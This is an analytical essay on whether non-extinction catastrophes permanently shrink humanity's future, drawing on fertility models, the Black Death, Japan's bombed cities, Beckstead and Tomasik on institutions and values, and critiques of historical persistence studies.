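Suppose the last billion dollars that governments spend on preventing extinction lowers its probability by 0.001 percentage points. If they have balanced their spending so that each last billion prevents the same number of expected deaths, the last billion spent on preventing a war that kills half of humanity must lower the war's probability by 0.002 points, since the war kills half as many people. Suppose also that humanity would otherwise have a constant population for a million years. If the war halves the population for 1,000 years before it returns to its old size, 0.05% of all future lives are lost. Dividing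 that by the 50% of people killed gives a ratio of 0.001, so a philanthropist trying to protect future lives would do a thousand times more good by working to prevent extinction. If the population never recovers, 50% of future lives are lost, the ratio is 1, and she has no reason to favour either.

A catastrophe can have a ratio of 1 and still be much less bad than extinction. A plague that permanently lowers the population by 10% has a ratio of 1 but removes only a tenth as much of the future as extinction would. The ratio compares what an extra dollar achieves against each, and an extra dollar reduces the risk of the plague more because governments stopped spending on it sooner.

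### What decides whether people have more children?

If a pandemic killed half of humanity and damaged nothing else, each surviving farmer would have twice as much land and each factory worker twice as many machines. Standard economic theory predicts that wages would rise because workers would be scarce, and that average wealth would rise because fewer people would own the same capital. The population's future would then depend on how these changes affected the number of children people had.

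Income may not affect how many children survivors have. In the social determinants model, couples aim for the family size that their culture considers ideal, whatever they earn. If survivors have just enough children to replace themselves, a population that has fallen from 8 billion to 4 billion stays at 4 billion until the norms change. If the population would have grown without the catastrophe, it also grows afterwards, but it remains half as large as it would have been. For a catastrophe of any size, the ratio of the lasting proportional loss to the initial one is 1.

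The Malthusian model is named after Thomas Malthus, who published his theory of population in 1798. In this model, natural resources such as farmland limit how many people can live, and people have more children when they are richer (an income effect). After the pandemic, the same land supports fewer people, so incomes rise and families have more than enough children to replace themselves until the population returns to its old limit. If it grew by 0.5% a year, a halved population would recover in about 140 years, and the population left after Parfit's war would recover in about 920. Over a million years, the ratio is close to zero. Malthus thought that people at the limit would always live at subsistence level, but Alexandrie and Eden use "Malthusian" for any world where resources limit the population, including one where everyone lives well.

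The economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro published the most widely used model of modern fertility in the late 1980s. In this model, parents value both their own consumption and having children. Greater wealth lets them afford more children, as in the Malthusian model, but higher wages also make the time spent raising children more valuable, so parents may work more and have fewer children (a substitution effect). The model has no fixed stock of land, since people can produce more of every kind of capital, so nothing pulls the population back to its former size. If families have too few children to replace themselves while wages are high, the population shrinks further. Once capital per person has returned to normal, births again match deaths, and the population stays at its reduced size.

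To see which effect is stronger, Alexandrie and Eden put standard numbers into the Barro-Becker model. Each child takes up 16% of a parent's working time, capital wears out at about 5% a year, and a third of all income goes to the owners of capital. They assume no technological progress, reasoning that new ideas will eventually become very hard to find. With these numbers, the population partially recovers after a catastrophe that kills fewer than about 13% of people. Above 13%, the long-run fall in population is proportionally larger than the initial one. The long-run fall is largest relative to the initial one, at just under 2.4 times, when a catastrophe kills about 35% of people. The population then ends up more than 80% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

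This amplification is limited, because no event can destroy more than 100% of the future. A catastrophe that kills half of humanity can have a ratio of at most 2, and one that kills 99% can barely exceed 1. Because both the model and its numbers are uncertain, Alexandrie and Eden caution that the calibration shows only that some catastrophes could have a ratio above 1. The 80% figure assumes that generations of survivors would respond to wages exactly as the model's parents do, and that no government or church would persuade them to have larger families, so it should not be read as a forecast.

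Only the Malthusian model clearly supports Parfit's assumption, and it fits the modern world worst of the three. Industry has made land and other resources so productive that they no longer limit the population, and fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. Many rich and middle-income countries now have too few births to replace the people who die.

### Wars that destroy factories as well as people

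Alexandrie and Eden estimate the world's capital at about $40,000 per person. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would leave each survivor with about $80,000. A nuclear war would also destroy cities and machines. If it killed half of humanity and destroyed half of the capital, each survivor would still have about $40,000.

They also assume constant returns to scale, meaning that half as many workers with half as many machines produce half as much. Wages, interest rates and wealth per person are then the same as before the war, so parents have no economic reason to have more or fewer children. The population stays half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1. This argument needs no calibration, because fertility in all the economic models depends on what each family earns and owns, not on how many other families exist.

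Recovery also depends on the war's effect on natural resources. In a Malthusian world, survivors with intact farmland would rebuild their machines and multiply until they reached the old population limit. But if the war ruined half the land for good, the limit would be 50% lower. In a summary of the chapter, Alexandrie says that no model implies recovery if people, capital and natural resources all shrink in the same proportion.

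| Model | Catastrophe kills people only | Catastrophe destroys people and capital equally |
|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | No recovery; ratio 1 | No recovery; ratio 1 |
| Malthusian | Full recovery; ratio near 0 | Full recovery if natural resources survive; ratio 1 if they shrink in proportion |
| Barro-Becker | Partial recovery below about 13%, amplification above it | No recovery; ratio 1 |

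If the argument is right, it also works in reverse, and adding people and capital together would permanently enlarge the population. Alexandrie and Eden use the example of malaria nets, which save a life for about $5,000. Giving each person saved an average share of capital costs another $40,000. At that rate, $100 adds about 0.002 of a person. If the world then stays larger by that proportion throughout a future of 10²⁴ lives, the gain is about 275 billion lives, over a thousand times another estimate of the benefit of spending $100 on pandemic prevention. Alexandrie and Eden do not take the figure literally. It mainly illustrates how large a benefit the assumption of permanence can produce, and is weaker evidence about how philanthropists should spend their money.

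As they acknowledge, the constant-returns assumption leaves out the effect of population on invention. Fewer people might have fewer ideas. The survivors' descendants would then be poorer as well as less numerous, and the loss would exceed 50%.

### Objections

The derivation gives every catastrophe its own budget, but spending on one usually affects others. Vaccine research, for example, lowers the chance of both mild pandemics and ones that kill everybody. Suppose a programme makes a pandemic that kills 10% of people one percentage point less likely, one that kills 50% a tenth of a point less likely, and extinction a hundredth of a point less likely. In expectation, it saves 0.16% of the current population. If humanity recovers fully from everything except extinction, the programme saves about 0.01% of the future, so the ratio of future saved to population saved is about 0.06, even if its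 founders describe it as extinction prevention. If humanity never recovers, the ratio is 1. Because a programme against moderate pandemics also lowers the risk of extinction, this overlap shrinks the differences between programmes, but it does not show that their ranking would reverse.

The assumption that governments spend their money well is also doubtful if Shulman and Thornley are right that governments spend far too little on catastrophes. The derivation takes the total budget as given, so a budget that is too small doesn't undermine it, but neglecting some catastrophes more than others does. The benefit of a philanthropist's dollar is the share of current lives it saves multiplied by the long-term value ratio. If governments neglect engineered pandemics so badly that a dollar spent there saves ten times as many current lives as one spent elsewhere, that could more than make up for a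 ratio of 0.2. The ratio alone can rank causes only if governments have removed all such differences.

The formula fails when governments spend nothing on a measure. For example, a government that cared only about current lives would not build a refuge. The philanthropist's first dollar for one might then be enormously valuable or nearly worthless, and we can't tell which from λ. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge the same limit for faster expansion into space, which could have a high ratio but brings few benefits soon.

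The most serious objection to the conclusion is that these fertility models were developed to explain decisions over a few generations, but a ratio of 1 requires the gap in population to last as long as humanity does. Suppose social norms keep a halved population at that size for 1,000 years, after which it grows to the new maximum that resources allow. If humanity lasts a million years, the ratio is 0.001, the same as if the Malthusian model had applied with a slow recovery. If humanity lasts only another 2,000 years, the ratio is 0.5. Alexandrie and Eden accordingly say that their challenge is strongest if the risk of extinction is high or fertility stays low.

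Resources might come to limit population again in several ways. People who inherit a tendency to want large families will leave more descendants, although demographers disagree about whether this can keep the whole population growing. Artificial intelligence might let machines do most of the work and multiply until they run short of energy or land. If resource limits did return, Alexandrie and Eden say, a catastrophe would have only a temporary effect on population. If machines did most of the work, killing half of the human workers would also no longer make labour scarce, so deaths would have less effect on wages. Cloning or copying minds could change reproduction so much that none of the models would apply.

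The paper notes that even a small chance of a crowded future can dominate the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that resources will eventually limit the population at a level 100 times higher than it would otherwise reach, and a 90% chance that they never will. The crowded future then contains over 90% of the expected number of people. If a catastrophe that kills half of humanity now makes no difference to the crowded future but permanently halves the population in the other, it eliminates about 4% of expected future lives, and its ratio is about 0.08. Someone who gives even modest odds to a crowded future therefore has reason to think that extinction prevention keeps most of its advantage, even if they don't believe that the Malthusian model describes the present.

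### Europe after the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed a large part of the population but left buildings, tools and land almost untouched, so it resembles the pandemic in the models. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reviews research by economists and historians. About 40% of Europeans died within five years, based on the average across 274 places with surviving records. Death rates varied greatly between neighbouring towns and were unrelated to a town's size or trade access, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the plague from those of earlier prosperity.

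Output fell at first after the plague because crops went unharvested and markets broke down. In England, wages adjusted for prices fell by about 20% in two years, then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century, as theory predicts when workers are scarce. Income per person also rose, but by less. In northern Italy, wages and income per person increased by similar amounts over the half-century after the plague. In Spain, which was already thinly populated, income per person fell. Jedwab and colleagues mention that trade and specialisation need a large enough market, so a smaller population can be poorer even if each person has more land.

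Europe's population recovered slowly from the Black Death. A region where 10% of people died had a population 13% to 15% lower by 1400, so the loss had grown over half a century. In many parts of Europe, the population continued to fall until about 1450, partly because the plague kept returning. England had around 5 million people in 1300 and 3 million in 1500. When populations grew again in the sixteenth century, wages fell, much as in the Malthusian model. The shortfall lasted about two centuries or more, which was terrible for the people who lived through it but short on a scale of a million years.

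Some evidence also points to a substitution effect. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that the shortage of workers led farmers in north-western Europe to turn fields into pasture, where women's labour was worth more. Women who could earn wages married later, and each two-year delay meant about one child fewer. But poorer people in England already married late before the plague, and some historians doubt that English fertility was unusually sensitive to the economy. Jedwab and colleagues treat the question as open. The episode cannot show how modern people, who have contraception and much higher incomes, would behave after a pandemic.

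The recovery of cities after the Black Death is a misleadingly encouraging guide to how the world would recover from a catastrophe. In a sample of 165 cities, one that lost 10% of its people was on average still 8.7% smaller in 1400, but by 1500 the average city had regained its former size. Deaths usually exceeded births in medieval cities, so they recovered mainly by attracting people from elsewhere. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500, many of them because people gradually left for better opportunities. A world that lost half its people could not recover this way, because nobody could move in from outside.

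### Bombed cities in Japan

The bombing of Japan in the Second World War tested recovery from the opposite kind of damage, since it destroyed much capital but killed a much smaller share of the people. American bombers attacked 66 cities, destroying almost half of their buildings and killing about 300,000 people. In *Bones, Bombs and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2001) followed the population of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965, most of which escaped the bombing almost entirely and served as a comparison.

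Davis and Weinstein asked whether cities that shrank more between 1940 and 1947 grew faster afterwards. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the part of wartime growth due to the bombing, then estimated how it related to later growth. A coefficient of 0 would mean the damage was permanent, and −1 would mean the cities had fully recovered. The estimate was −1.05 for growth up to 1960. When they accounted for pre-war growth, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, which puts full recovery at less than twenty years after the war. Government spending on reconstruction explained less than one percentage point of growth in the four worst-hit cities, which grew by 55% to 96%.

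These cities had lost population mainly because refugees left, rather than because people died. In the 144 cities that recorded casualties, the dead were on average 1% of the population, and most of the people who had left could return. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were the exceptions, because the atomic bombs killed about 21% and 8.5% of their residents. Both cities returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer, so newcomers must have replaced many of the dead.

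Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of Japan's total population. If a catastrophe killed half the people in every city, no city's share would change, and their method would detect no damage. Their findings show that people return to the same places, even after severe destruction, when the rest of the country can supply food, materials and migrants, but not that a country, let alone the world, regains its lost population.

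Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery to geography, since bombing does not move rivers or harbours. They found that regions of Japan with more Stone Age archaeological sites were also more densely populated in 1998 (correlation 0.53). Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that the layout of Hiroshima recovered within five years of the bombing, and they explain this largely by the benefits that people and businesses gain from being close to one another. After a global catastrophe, rivers and harbours would still attract survivors, but there might be too few people for closeness to bring the same benefits.

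Recovery also differed between countries. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a Broadstreet blog article on later research, reports that bombed West German cities regained their populations much as Japan's had, but East German cities did not follow that pattern. Both halves of Germany were bombed in the same war, so the destruction alone cannot explain the difference.

### Could survivors restart farming and industry?

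All three fertility models assume that the survivors can go on producing. Under constant returns to scale, a tenth of the workforce with a tenth of the machines still makes a tenth of the goods, but some machines need a minimum number of people to run them. Medieval Egypt's farms, for example, relied on irrigation works that cost about the same to maintain however many people there were. Jedwab and colleagues report that after the Black Death the works fell into disrepair, floods followed, harvests shrank and some farmers became bandits, which made repairs harder still. Real wages fell in Cairo while they rose in England. The plague killed only people, but the loss of people then destroyed capital and land. A modern power grid or fertiliser industry might be vulnerable in the same way, in which case a pandemic that left every factory standing could have the lasting effects of a war.

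Recovery seems to depend less on the number of survivors than on their ability to cooperate. Japan had only about 34 million people in 1872, near the start of its industrial revolution, fewer than half the 80 million who would survive Parfit's war. About half its workers were still farmers in 1920, but by the end of the century it was one of the most industrialised countries in the world. Like Japan in the 1870s, survivors would mostly need to copy existing technology, which is easier than inventing it. But Japan's people lived in one country under one government, which paid to import Western machines from economies that already made them. Scattered groups of survivors might have no working economy to copy from and no one to trade with except each other.

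Farming would probably be easier to recover than industry. People invented it more than once, and survivors would start with crops and animals that the first farmers had to domesticate, along with books, tools and scrap metal. Industry depends on energy, and people have already used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so survivors might rely on wood, water power and salvaged equipment for a long time. Even a 10,000-year delay in rebuilding industry would be small on the scale of a million years, but a society that never rebuilt it could lose most of its potential future even if its population were stable and well fed.

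## Could survivors be left with worse institutions or values?

Survivors might rebuild their farms and factories but lose their universities, elections or tolerance of disagreement. Beckstead took up this danger two years after his thesis, while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Many people who cared about the distant future believed humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so they thought extinction was almost the only catastrophe worth working on.

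### Likely disasters and unlikely extinction

Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, distinguishes level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, as an extreme pandemic might, from level 2 events, which kill everyone. Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of an institute that studies the dangers of AI, had argued that people are adaptable and that enough of them would survive most disasters, in bunkers stocked with food and medicine, to preserve the species. Beckstead agrees that most disasters would leave survivors, but he recommends a "dual focus" on both levels. His argument adopts his opponents' assumption that what matters most is whether civilisation eventually achieves a large part of its potential.

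He multiplies two probabilities. For every hazard he knows of, except possibly advanced AI, he thinks a level 1 event is much more likely than extinction. He thinks full recovery from a level 1 event is significantly more likely than not, but not certain. He guesses that the resulting risk of a level 1 event without full recovery is in roughly the same range as the risk of extinction.

Beckstead gives no numbers, but the calculation is easy to illustrate. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a level 1 event this century and a 1% chance that civilisation would never recover from it. The chance that both happen is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%. If failing to recover would destroy everything of value in the future, this is as bad as a 0.1% chance of extinction. If it would destroy only a fifth of that value, it is as bad as a 0.02% chance. In general,

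expected share of future value lost = q × r × m,

where q is the probability of the event, r is the probability of incomplete recovery, and m is the share of future value lost in that case.

Whether this matches the risk of extinction depends on the hazard. In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik quotes the median answers from a 2008 survey on catastrophic risks. The last column below, calculated from those answers, shows how much of the future's value survivors would have to lose, on average, for the disasters humanity survives to do as much expected damage as extinction.

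| Hazard | More than 1 billion dead | Extinction | Average loss needed to match extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | 100% |

The calculation is rough, because it subtracts one median from another and the survey is old, but it suggests that Beckstead's conclusion is much safer for natural pandemics than for engineered ones. For nuclear war, a 5% chance of permanent collapse would fall short of the 11% average. That threshold depends heavily on the estimate of extinction risk, and it was only about 2% with Ord's much lower figure for nuclear existential catastrophe.

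### Why progress might not resume

Part of Beckstead's case is that the scientific, technological and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel in history, and scholars disagree about what caused it. The historian David Christian told him that some general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and generations. Christian pointed out that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had little contact with one another, yet developed along similar lines at different speeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr disagreed. He thinks Europe's Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that valued experiments and questioned authority. Without it, he argues, no other country would have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

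If Christian is right, a catastrophe would mainly delay development, but if Mokyr is right, it could destroy a scientific culture that might not arise again. Mokyr's account makes the first scientific culture look like an accident, but survivors would inherit its books and know that it worked, so a second would not necessarily be as unlikely.

Past disasters can't settle the question, because no level 1 event has occurred since modern science began. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, by the estimates Beckstead cites, but it came before the period of rapid progress. The 1918 influenza killed 3–5% of humanity, and neither world war killed more than about 4%.

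A catastrophe might destroy practical scientific knowledge. Scientists learn much of how to do original research by working alongside experienced people, and could not easily learn it from books. Progress also depends on inventors who can turn discoveries into technology and on institutions that pay for the work. Innovative science is concentrated in fairly few places. If a disaster struck those places especially hard, research might stall for decades, or scientific culture might disappear and progress might return to its pre-industrial pace.

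Beckstead worries about what else could happen during a stall, though the delay itself would take up only a tiny share of a long future. Suppose scientific progress stops for 200 years, and the survivors face a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from weapons that people already know how to make. The chance that humanity dies out before progress resumes is then 18%. Even a risk of one in a million a year, which might come from natural hazards alone, adds up to 1% over 10,000 years. Only the extra risk counts towards the score, so the loss is smaller if humanity would have faced many of the same dangers anyway, and larger if progress would soon have brought protection, such as settlements on other planets.

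A long enough stall in recovery could also do damage, even without another disaster. Survivors might burn the remaining fossil fuels before they found a replacement, which would make it harder to rebuild industry later. If scientific culture never returned, humanity might never develop the technology to settle space.

### Power and values after a disaster

Beckstead thinks social progress is just as poorly understood and possibly just as fragile. His examples are the spread of democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery, and women's equality. A change in the balance of power could reverse these gains. If a pandemic or war did most of its damage in open societies, authoritarian states would become relatively stronger, even if they had also suffered. A regime with as much influence as the United States has today could then shape the rest of the world's politics and culture.

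Such a regime might fall within a few generations, as many have. The danger is greatest if it is still in power when someone invents the means to make its rule permanent. The catastrophe would then have caused the loss indirectly, by affecting who held power at that time.

A harsher culture could also become established without a dictator. Some societies reinforce openness and equality, and others might reinforce very different values just as effectively. Beckstead adds that one culture could more easily dominate if the world's culture keeps becoming more uniform. He also suggests that the social progress of recent centuries may depend on scientific institutions, in which case losing those institutions would endanger that progress.

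A catastrophe could also leave survivors in a more violent world. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War, even though it and the United States never fought each other directly. If a catastrophe reversed the long decline in wars between states while technology kept advancing, a similar programme could produce something far deadlier. People in a poorer and more hostile world might also make irreversible mistakes with technologies such as geoengineering, genetic enhancement or superintelligent AI.

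Worse values or worse government would be a diminution if the harm is proportional. More war and more reckless use of technology would raise the annual risk of extinction, and a single disaster could have both effects.

Each mechanism requires several things to go wrong in turn. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a level 1 event falls mainly on open societies, a 20% chance that an authoritarian power then dominates the world, and a 10% chance that it stays in power until technology makes its rule permanent. The chance of all three is 0.6%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how several unlikely scenarios could add up to a figure like 1% for incomplete recovery. Such a figure is hard to defend, because a small change to each probability can alter the product several times over.

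### Would survivors cooperate less?

Tomasik emphasizes how a catastrophe would affect compromise, meaning arrangements between countries and factions that give each more of what it wants than fighting would. He is especially concerned with the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A cautious, cooperative world would have time to build AGI in a way that respected many people's values, but in a race each side would use whatever it could get to work first.

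He reasons that catastrophes cause dislocation, which makes war more likely, and that war encourages governments to develop technology quickly, accept greater risks and distrust their rivals. His evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War with a project that employed over 130,000 people. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed during the Cold War, and India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs because of conflicts with their neighbours. But these examples can't show how often conflict leads to restraint instead, because they include only countries that built the bomb.

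Tomasik thinks a future shaped by an AGI race might be worse than a cooperative one by 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000%. Figures above 100% are possible because he thinks a bad future could contain more suffering than anything good in it could outweigh. He also recommends reducing the estimate for the chance that the outcome doesn't depend on what happens in the coming decades, and he puts the chance that it does at more than a third. If a pandemic raises the probability of a race by 5 percentage points, a race would make the future 50% worse, and there is a one-third chance that the outcome depends on the coming decades, the expected loss is about 0.8%. Using his 10% or 1,000% figure instead of 50% would make that loss five times smaller or twenty times larger.

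Tomasik meant his conclusion to appeal even to people who care only about reducing suffering, some of whom would prefer extinction to a long future. He originally thought they might still oppose catastrophes, because a disrupted world would probably be crueller. In 2015 he added that he had become less hopeful about this, since some hazards, such as malicious biotechnology, could well kill everyone rather than just cause conflict. He stopped supporting work on existential risks other than AGI. His argument also gives no support to bunkers, which help people survive a disaster but don't prevent the disorder that follows. People who think the future will probably be good can accept his account of how disasters damage cooperation and still support both bunkers and work on other existential risks.

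### Could a disaster leave better institutions?

The usual example of a catastrophe that led to better institutions is the Second World War. It killed tens of millions of people, but afterward the victors founded the United Nations to prevent another such war, and West Germany and Japan became stable democracies. Tomasik calls this effect inoculation, because a limited harm now may protect against a greater one later.

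The same war also left Eastern Europe under one-party rule for four decades. The First World War was followed by the League of Nations, which failed, and Tomasik argues that the Second World War would not have happened without the First. He thinks wars usually lead to more wars and rarely inoculate people against them. Beckstead adds that the Second World War could have ended much worse, with lasting consequences for social progress. Governments that had survived the war built the institutions of 1945, above all the government of the United States, whose mainland was almost untouched. After a disaster that killed ten times as many people, there might be no such government to organise the peace.

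Beckstead considers other ways a catastrophe might help. It might serve as a warning, so that survivors prepared better for a disaster that could kill everyone. He replies that people draw narrow lessons. Campaigners often cite the 1918 influenza to argue for better pandemic defences, but it has done little to make anyone worry about nuclear weapons. A setback to industry might also give society more time to mature before it invents something dangerous. He doubts that people can prepare usefully for a technology decades in advance, and thinks it matters more that capable people in good institutions are in charge when it arrives. Some people hope that a collapse would end modern harms, such as inequality or the treatment of animals, but Beckstead thinks there are much less harmful ways to correct those.

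These replies make improvement seem less likely, but they don't rule it out. In a score, m, the share of future value lost, should therefore be negative when the survivors' world turns out better than it would have been without the catastrophe. Suppose that after a war there is an 80% chance of no lasting change, a 12% chance that the future is 10% worse and an 8% chance that it is 10% better. The expected loss is 1.2% − 0.8%, or 0.4%, whereas counting only the bad outcomes would give 1.2%.

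If the good and bad outcomes were equally likely, the expected loss would be zero, the same as for full recovery. The two cases would still differ in how much postwar choices matter. If the world is certain to recover fully, nothing anyone does about institutions after the war has lasting consequences. But if the war could make the future 10% better or 10% worse, shifting one percentage point of probability from the bad outcome to the good one adds 0.2% to the future's expected value. Uncertainty about whether a war would improve or worsen the future therefore weakens the long-run case for preventing it, but strengthens the case for planning for its aftermath. The reason to prevent the deaths is unaffected.

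Much of the disagreement about whether a catastrophe would make the long-term future better or worse depends on how good our present course is. Tomasik describes a severe catastrophe as a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society develops. Suppose the roll is equally likely to produce a future of any value from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best possible, so the average is 50. Rolling again would lower the expected value of the future by 29% if our present course leads to a future worth 70, but raise it by 67% if our present course leads to one worth 30.

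Tomasik and Beckstead both think we are in a favourable position now, because today's societies are much more peaceful and humane than most earlier ones. This is some evidence that survivors would end up with worse institutions or values, but the past may be the wrong comparison. Survivors would inherit many of our laws, books and moral beliefs, so the world they built would probably be more like ours than like ancient Sparta. Tomasik also considers the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that only societies with inclusive institutions can keep innovating at the technological frontier. If they are right, inclusive societies would tend to win control of the future again. Either consideration would reduce the expected loss without turning it into a gain.

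### Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote

A damaged culture can lower the value of the future only if its values last. Some economists have tried to test whether values last by comparing places with different histories. When the Black Death reached Germany, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), asked whether the towns where this happened were also more hostile to Jews nearly 600 years later. They found 325 towns with Jewish residents in both periods and clear records of what happened in 1348–50. Mobs had attacked Jews in 235 of them.

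| Outcome | Towns without a pogrom in 1348–50 | Towns with one |
|---|---|---|
| Violent attack on Jews in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi share of the vote, May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, per 10,000 residents | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

They chose the 1928 election because the Nazi Party played down its antisemitism afterwards to attract more voters. After they allowed for differences in population and in the shares of Jews and Protestants, the gap in the vote was still 1.4 percentage points. Location did not explain the gap either, since it was 1.2 points when they compared each town with the two nearest towns that had the opposite history, typically about 20 miles away.

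The sixfold difference in attacks during the 1920s is uncertain because it compares 19 towns out of 232 with one town out of 88. One more town with an attack in the smaller group would have reduced the difference to less than fourfold. The differences in voting are better supported but small. A town's medieval history, size and religious make-up together account for only about 4% of the variation in the Nazi vote.

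Prejudice against Jews survived even though Jews had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that parents passed it on, and that local customs helped. Passion plays often portrayed Jews as the killers of Christ, churches displayed insulting sculptures, and the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on Jews every year until 1968. Most of the towns were small, and few outsiders moved in. In related work, they also look for the link in German surveys from the 1990s and 2000s.

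The link was significantly weaker in cities with more contact with outsiders, including the trading cities of the Hanseatic League in northern Germany, southern cities that were open to trade, and cities that grew quickly after 1750. A global catastrophe could cut survivors off from one another, and isolated communities might preserve whatever values they happened to have when the disaster struck, including good ones.

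The study is evidence that a difference in values can last for centuries, but not that a catastrophe can create one. Voigtländer and Voth treat the pogroms as a sign that the plague brought existing hatred into the open. They think defeat in the First World War did the same, since antisemitic parties had shrunk to near insignificance by 1914 and antisemitism then rose across Germany. If that is right, a disaster may do most of its harm by letting people act on old hatreds.

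### The slave trade and trust

The African slave trade is closer to what Beckstead fears, because the disaster itself may have changed people's values. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) estimated how many people slave traders shipped from each ethnic group across the Atlantic and Indian Oceans between 1400 and 1900. They compared these numbers with a 2005 survey of how much Africans trusted other people. Individuals whose ancestors had suffered more raids were less trusting, about a century after the trade ended.

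Less trusting groups may have been easier to enslave, or more willing to sell captives, in which case the mistrust came before the slave trade. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon used the distance of each group's historical homeland from the coast, since groups nearer the coast lost more people to the traders. They assumed that, after accounting for how far from the coast each person lives now, this distance affected trust today only through the slave trade. The link between the slave trade and mistrust remained, and their checks supported the assumption.

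Nunn and Wantchekon also looked at people who no longer lived where their ancestors had. Moving away would remove most of the effect if the slave trade had reduced trust by leaving behind bad courts or corrupt local governments, but not if it had changed the beliefs that parents teach their children. They found that most of the effect came from things people carried with them, such as norms, beliefs and values. A catastrophe that worked this way could leave damage that new institutions would not quickly repair.

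Unlike the disasters that Beckstead discusses, the slave trade continued for centuries and gave people in every generation a reason to distrust their neighbours. A two-year pandemic might have a much weaker lasting effect.

### Could these patterns be statistical accidents?

Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, has argued that many studies of this kind greatly overstate their certainty. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Kelly generated pairs of unrelated variables with realistic geographic patterns and found that ordinary methods often indicated a strong connection between them. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied basic checks to 25 well-known studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the best-known results were no longer statistically significant.

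Places near one another are usually alike, so 20 neighbouring towns that share a dialect, a religion and a history provide much less evidence than 20 towns scattered at random. Many characteristics also change gradually across a map. Southern Italy differs from northern Italy in dozens of ways, so almost anything that was more common in the south 500 years ago will appear to predict almost anything more common there today.

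Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate this with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town unrelated "historical" and "modern" values, but made both similar among neighbours. A standard test found a significant relationship 38% of the time, when it should have found one about 5% of the time.

Conley and Kelly then re-examined 30 published studies. They first allowed for broad geographical patterns by fitting a flexible surface over the map. They then divided the map into a few large regions, usually four, and estimated uncertainty from the differences between regions, which are more nearly independent than individual towns. Only two of the 30 studies still had a significant result at the 5% level. One of them examined whether places with more persecution under the Spanish Inquisition are poorer today, and its result was no longer significant when they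 used a second method.

The evidence weakened for both studies described above, but much more for the one on the slave trade. A p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least as strong as the observed one if none exists. For the link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote, the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.07, or to as much as 0.12 with Germany divided into a different number of regions. For the link between the slave trade and trust in neighbours, it rose from less than 0.001 to 0.58.

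The result for the slave trade depends more on the new controls than on the treatment of uncertainty. The link stayed strong with only a simple geographical trend added, but vanished when Conley and Kelly used the flexible surface and allowed separately for the Fon, Yoruba and Ibo areas, roughly where the main cities of western Nigeria are. The original result may have reflected some other peculiarity of those areas. But traders took great numbers of people from all three, so the adjustment may also have removed part of the effect Nunn and Wantchekon were trying to measure.

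Conley and Kelly do not claim to have disproved anything. They tested one main regression from each paper, and a result that is not significant may still be real. Their method is also strict, because with four regions a result must be about 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of the usual two. They conclude that the effects of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that the available data can't show which.

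This critique doesn't fully account for some of the evidence in the original papers. A gradual change across Germany can't explain why towns 20 miles apart voted differently. Nearby towns are still not independent, though, so the margin of error for that comparison may also be too small. For the slave trade, the comparison among people who had moved away from their ancestral homes is more persuasive than the one based on distance from the coast, which changes smoothly across a map and is therefore the kind of variable that produces false results. The case for six centuries of persistent antisemitism is therefore weaker than it first seemed, but still reasonable. The case that the slave trade made people less trusting is plausible, but much less secure than its original p-value implied.

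Even if both findings are correct, we can't infer from them how a global catastrophe would change values. Like the study of Japan's bombed cities, they are based on comparisons between places, so they wouldn't reflect a change that happened everywhere. They also don't show permanent damage. If worse values reduced the quality of life by 5% for 600 years and then faded, a million-year future would lose only 0.003% of its value.

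## How long would the damage last?

Even if those worse values had made life worthless for all 600 years, a million-year future would have lost only 0.06% of its value. The score of a survived catastrophe therefore depends mostly on how long its effects last.

### A small chance of permanence

Damage seldom ends on a set date, so it is more realistic to assume that each year brings some chance of a reform, a revolution or another event that erases it. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the damage lasts 1,000 years on average (its mean life). The probability that it still exists after t years is e^(−t/1,000), which is 37% after 1,000 years and less than 1% after 5,000. Damage that fades gradually along the same curve gets the same score.

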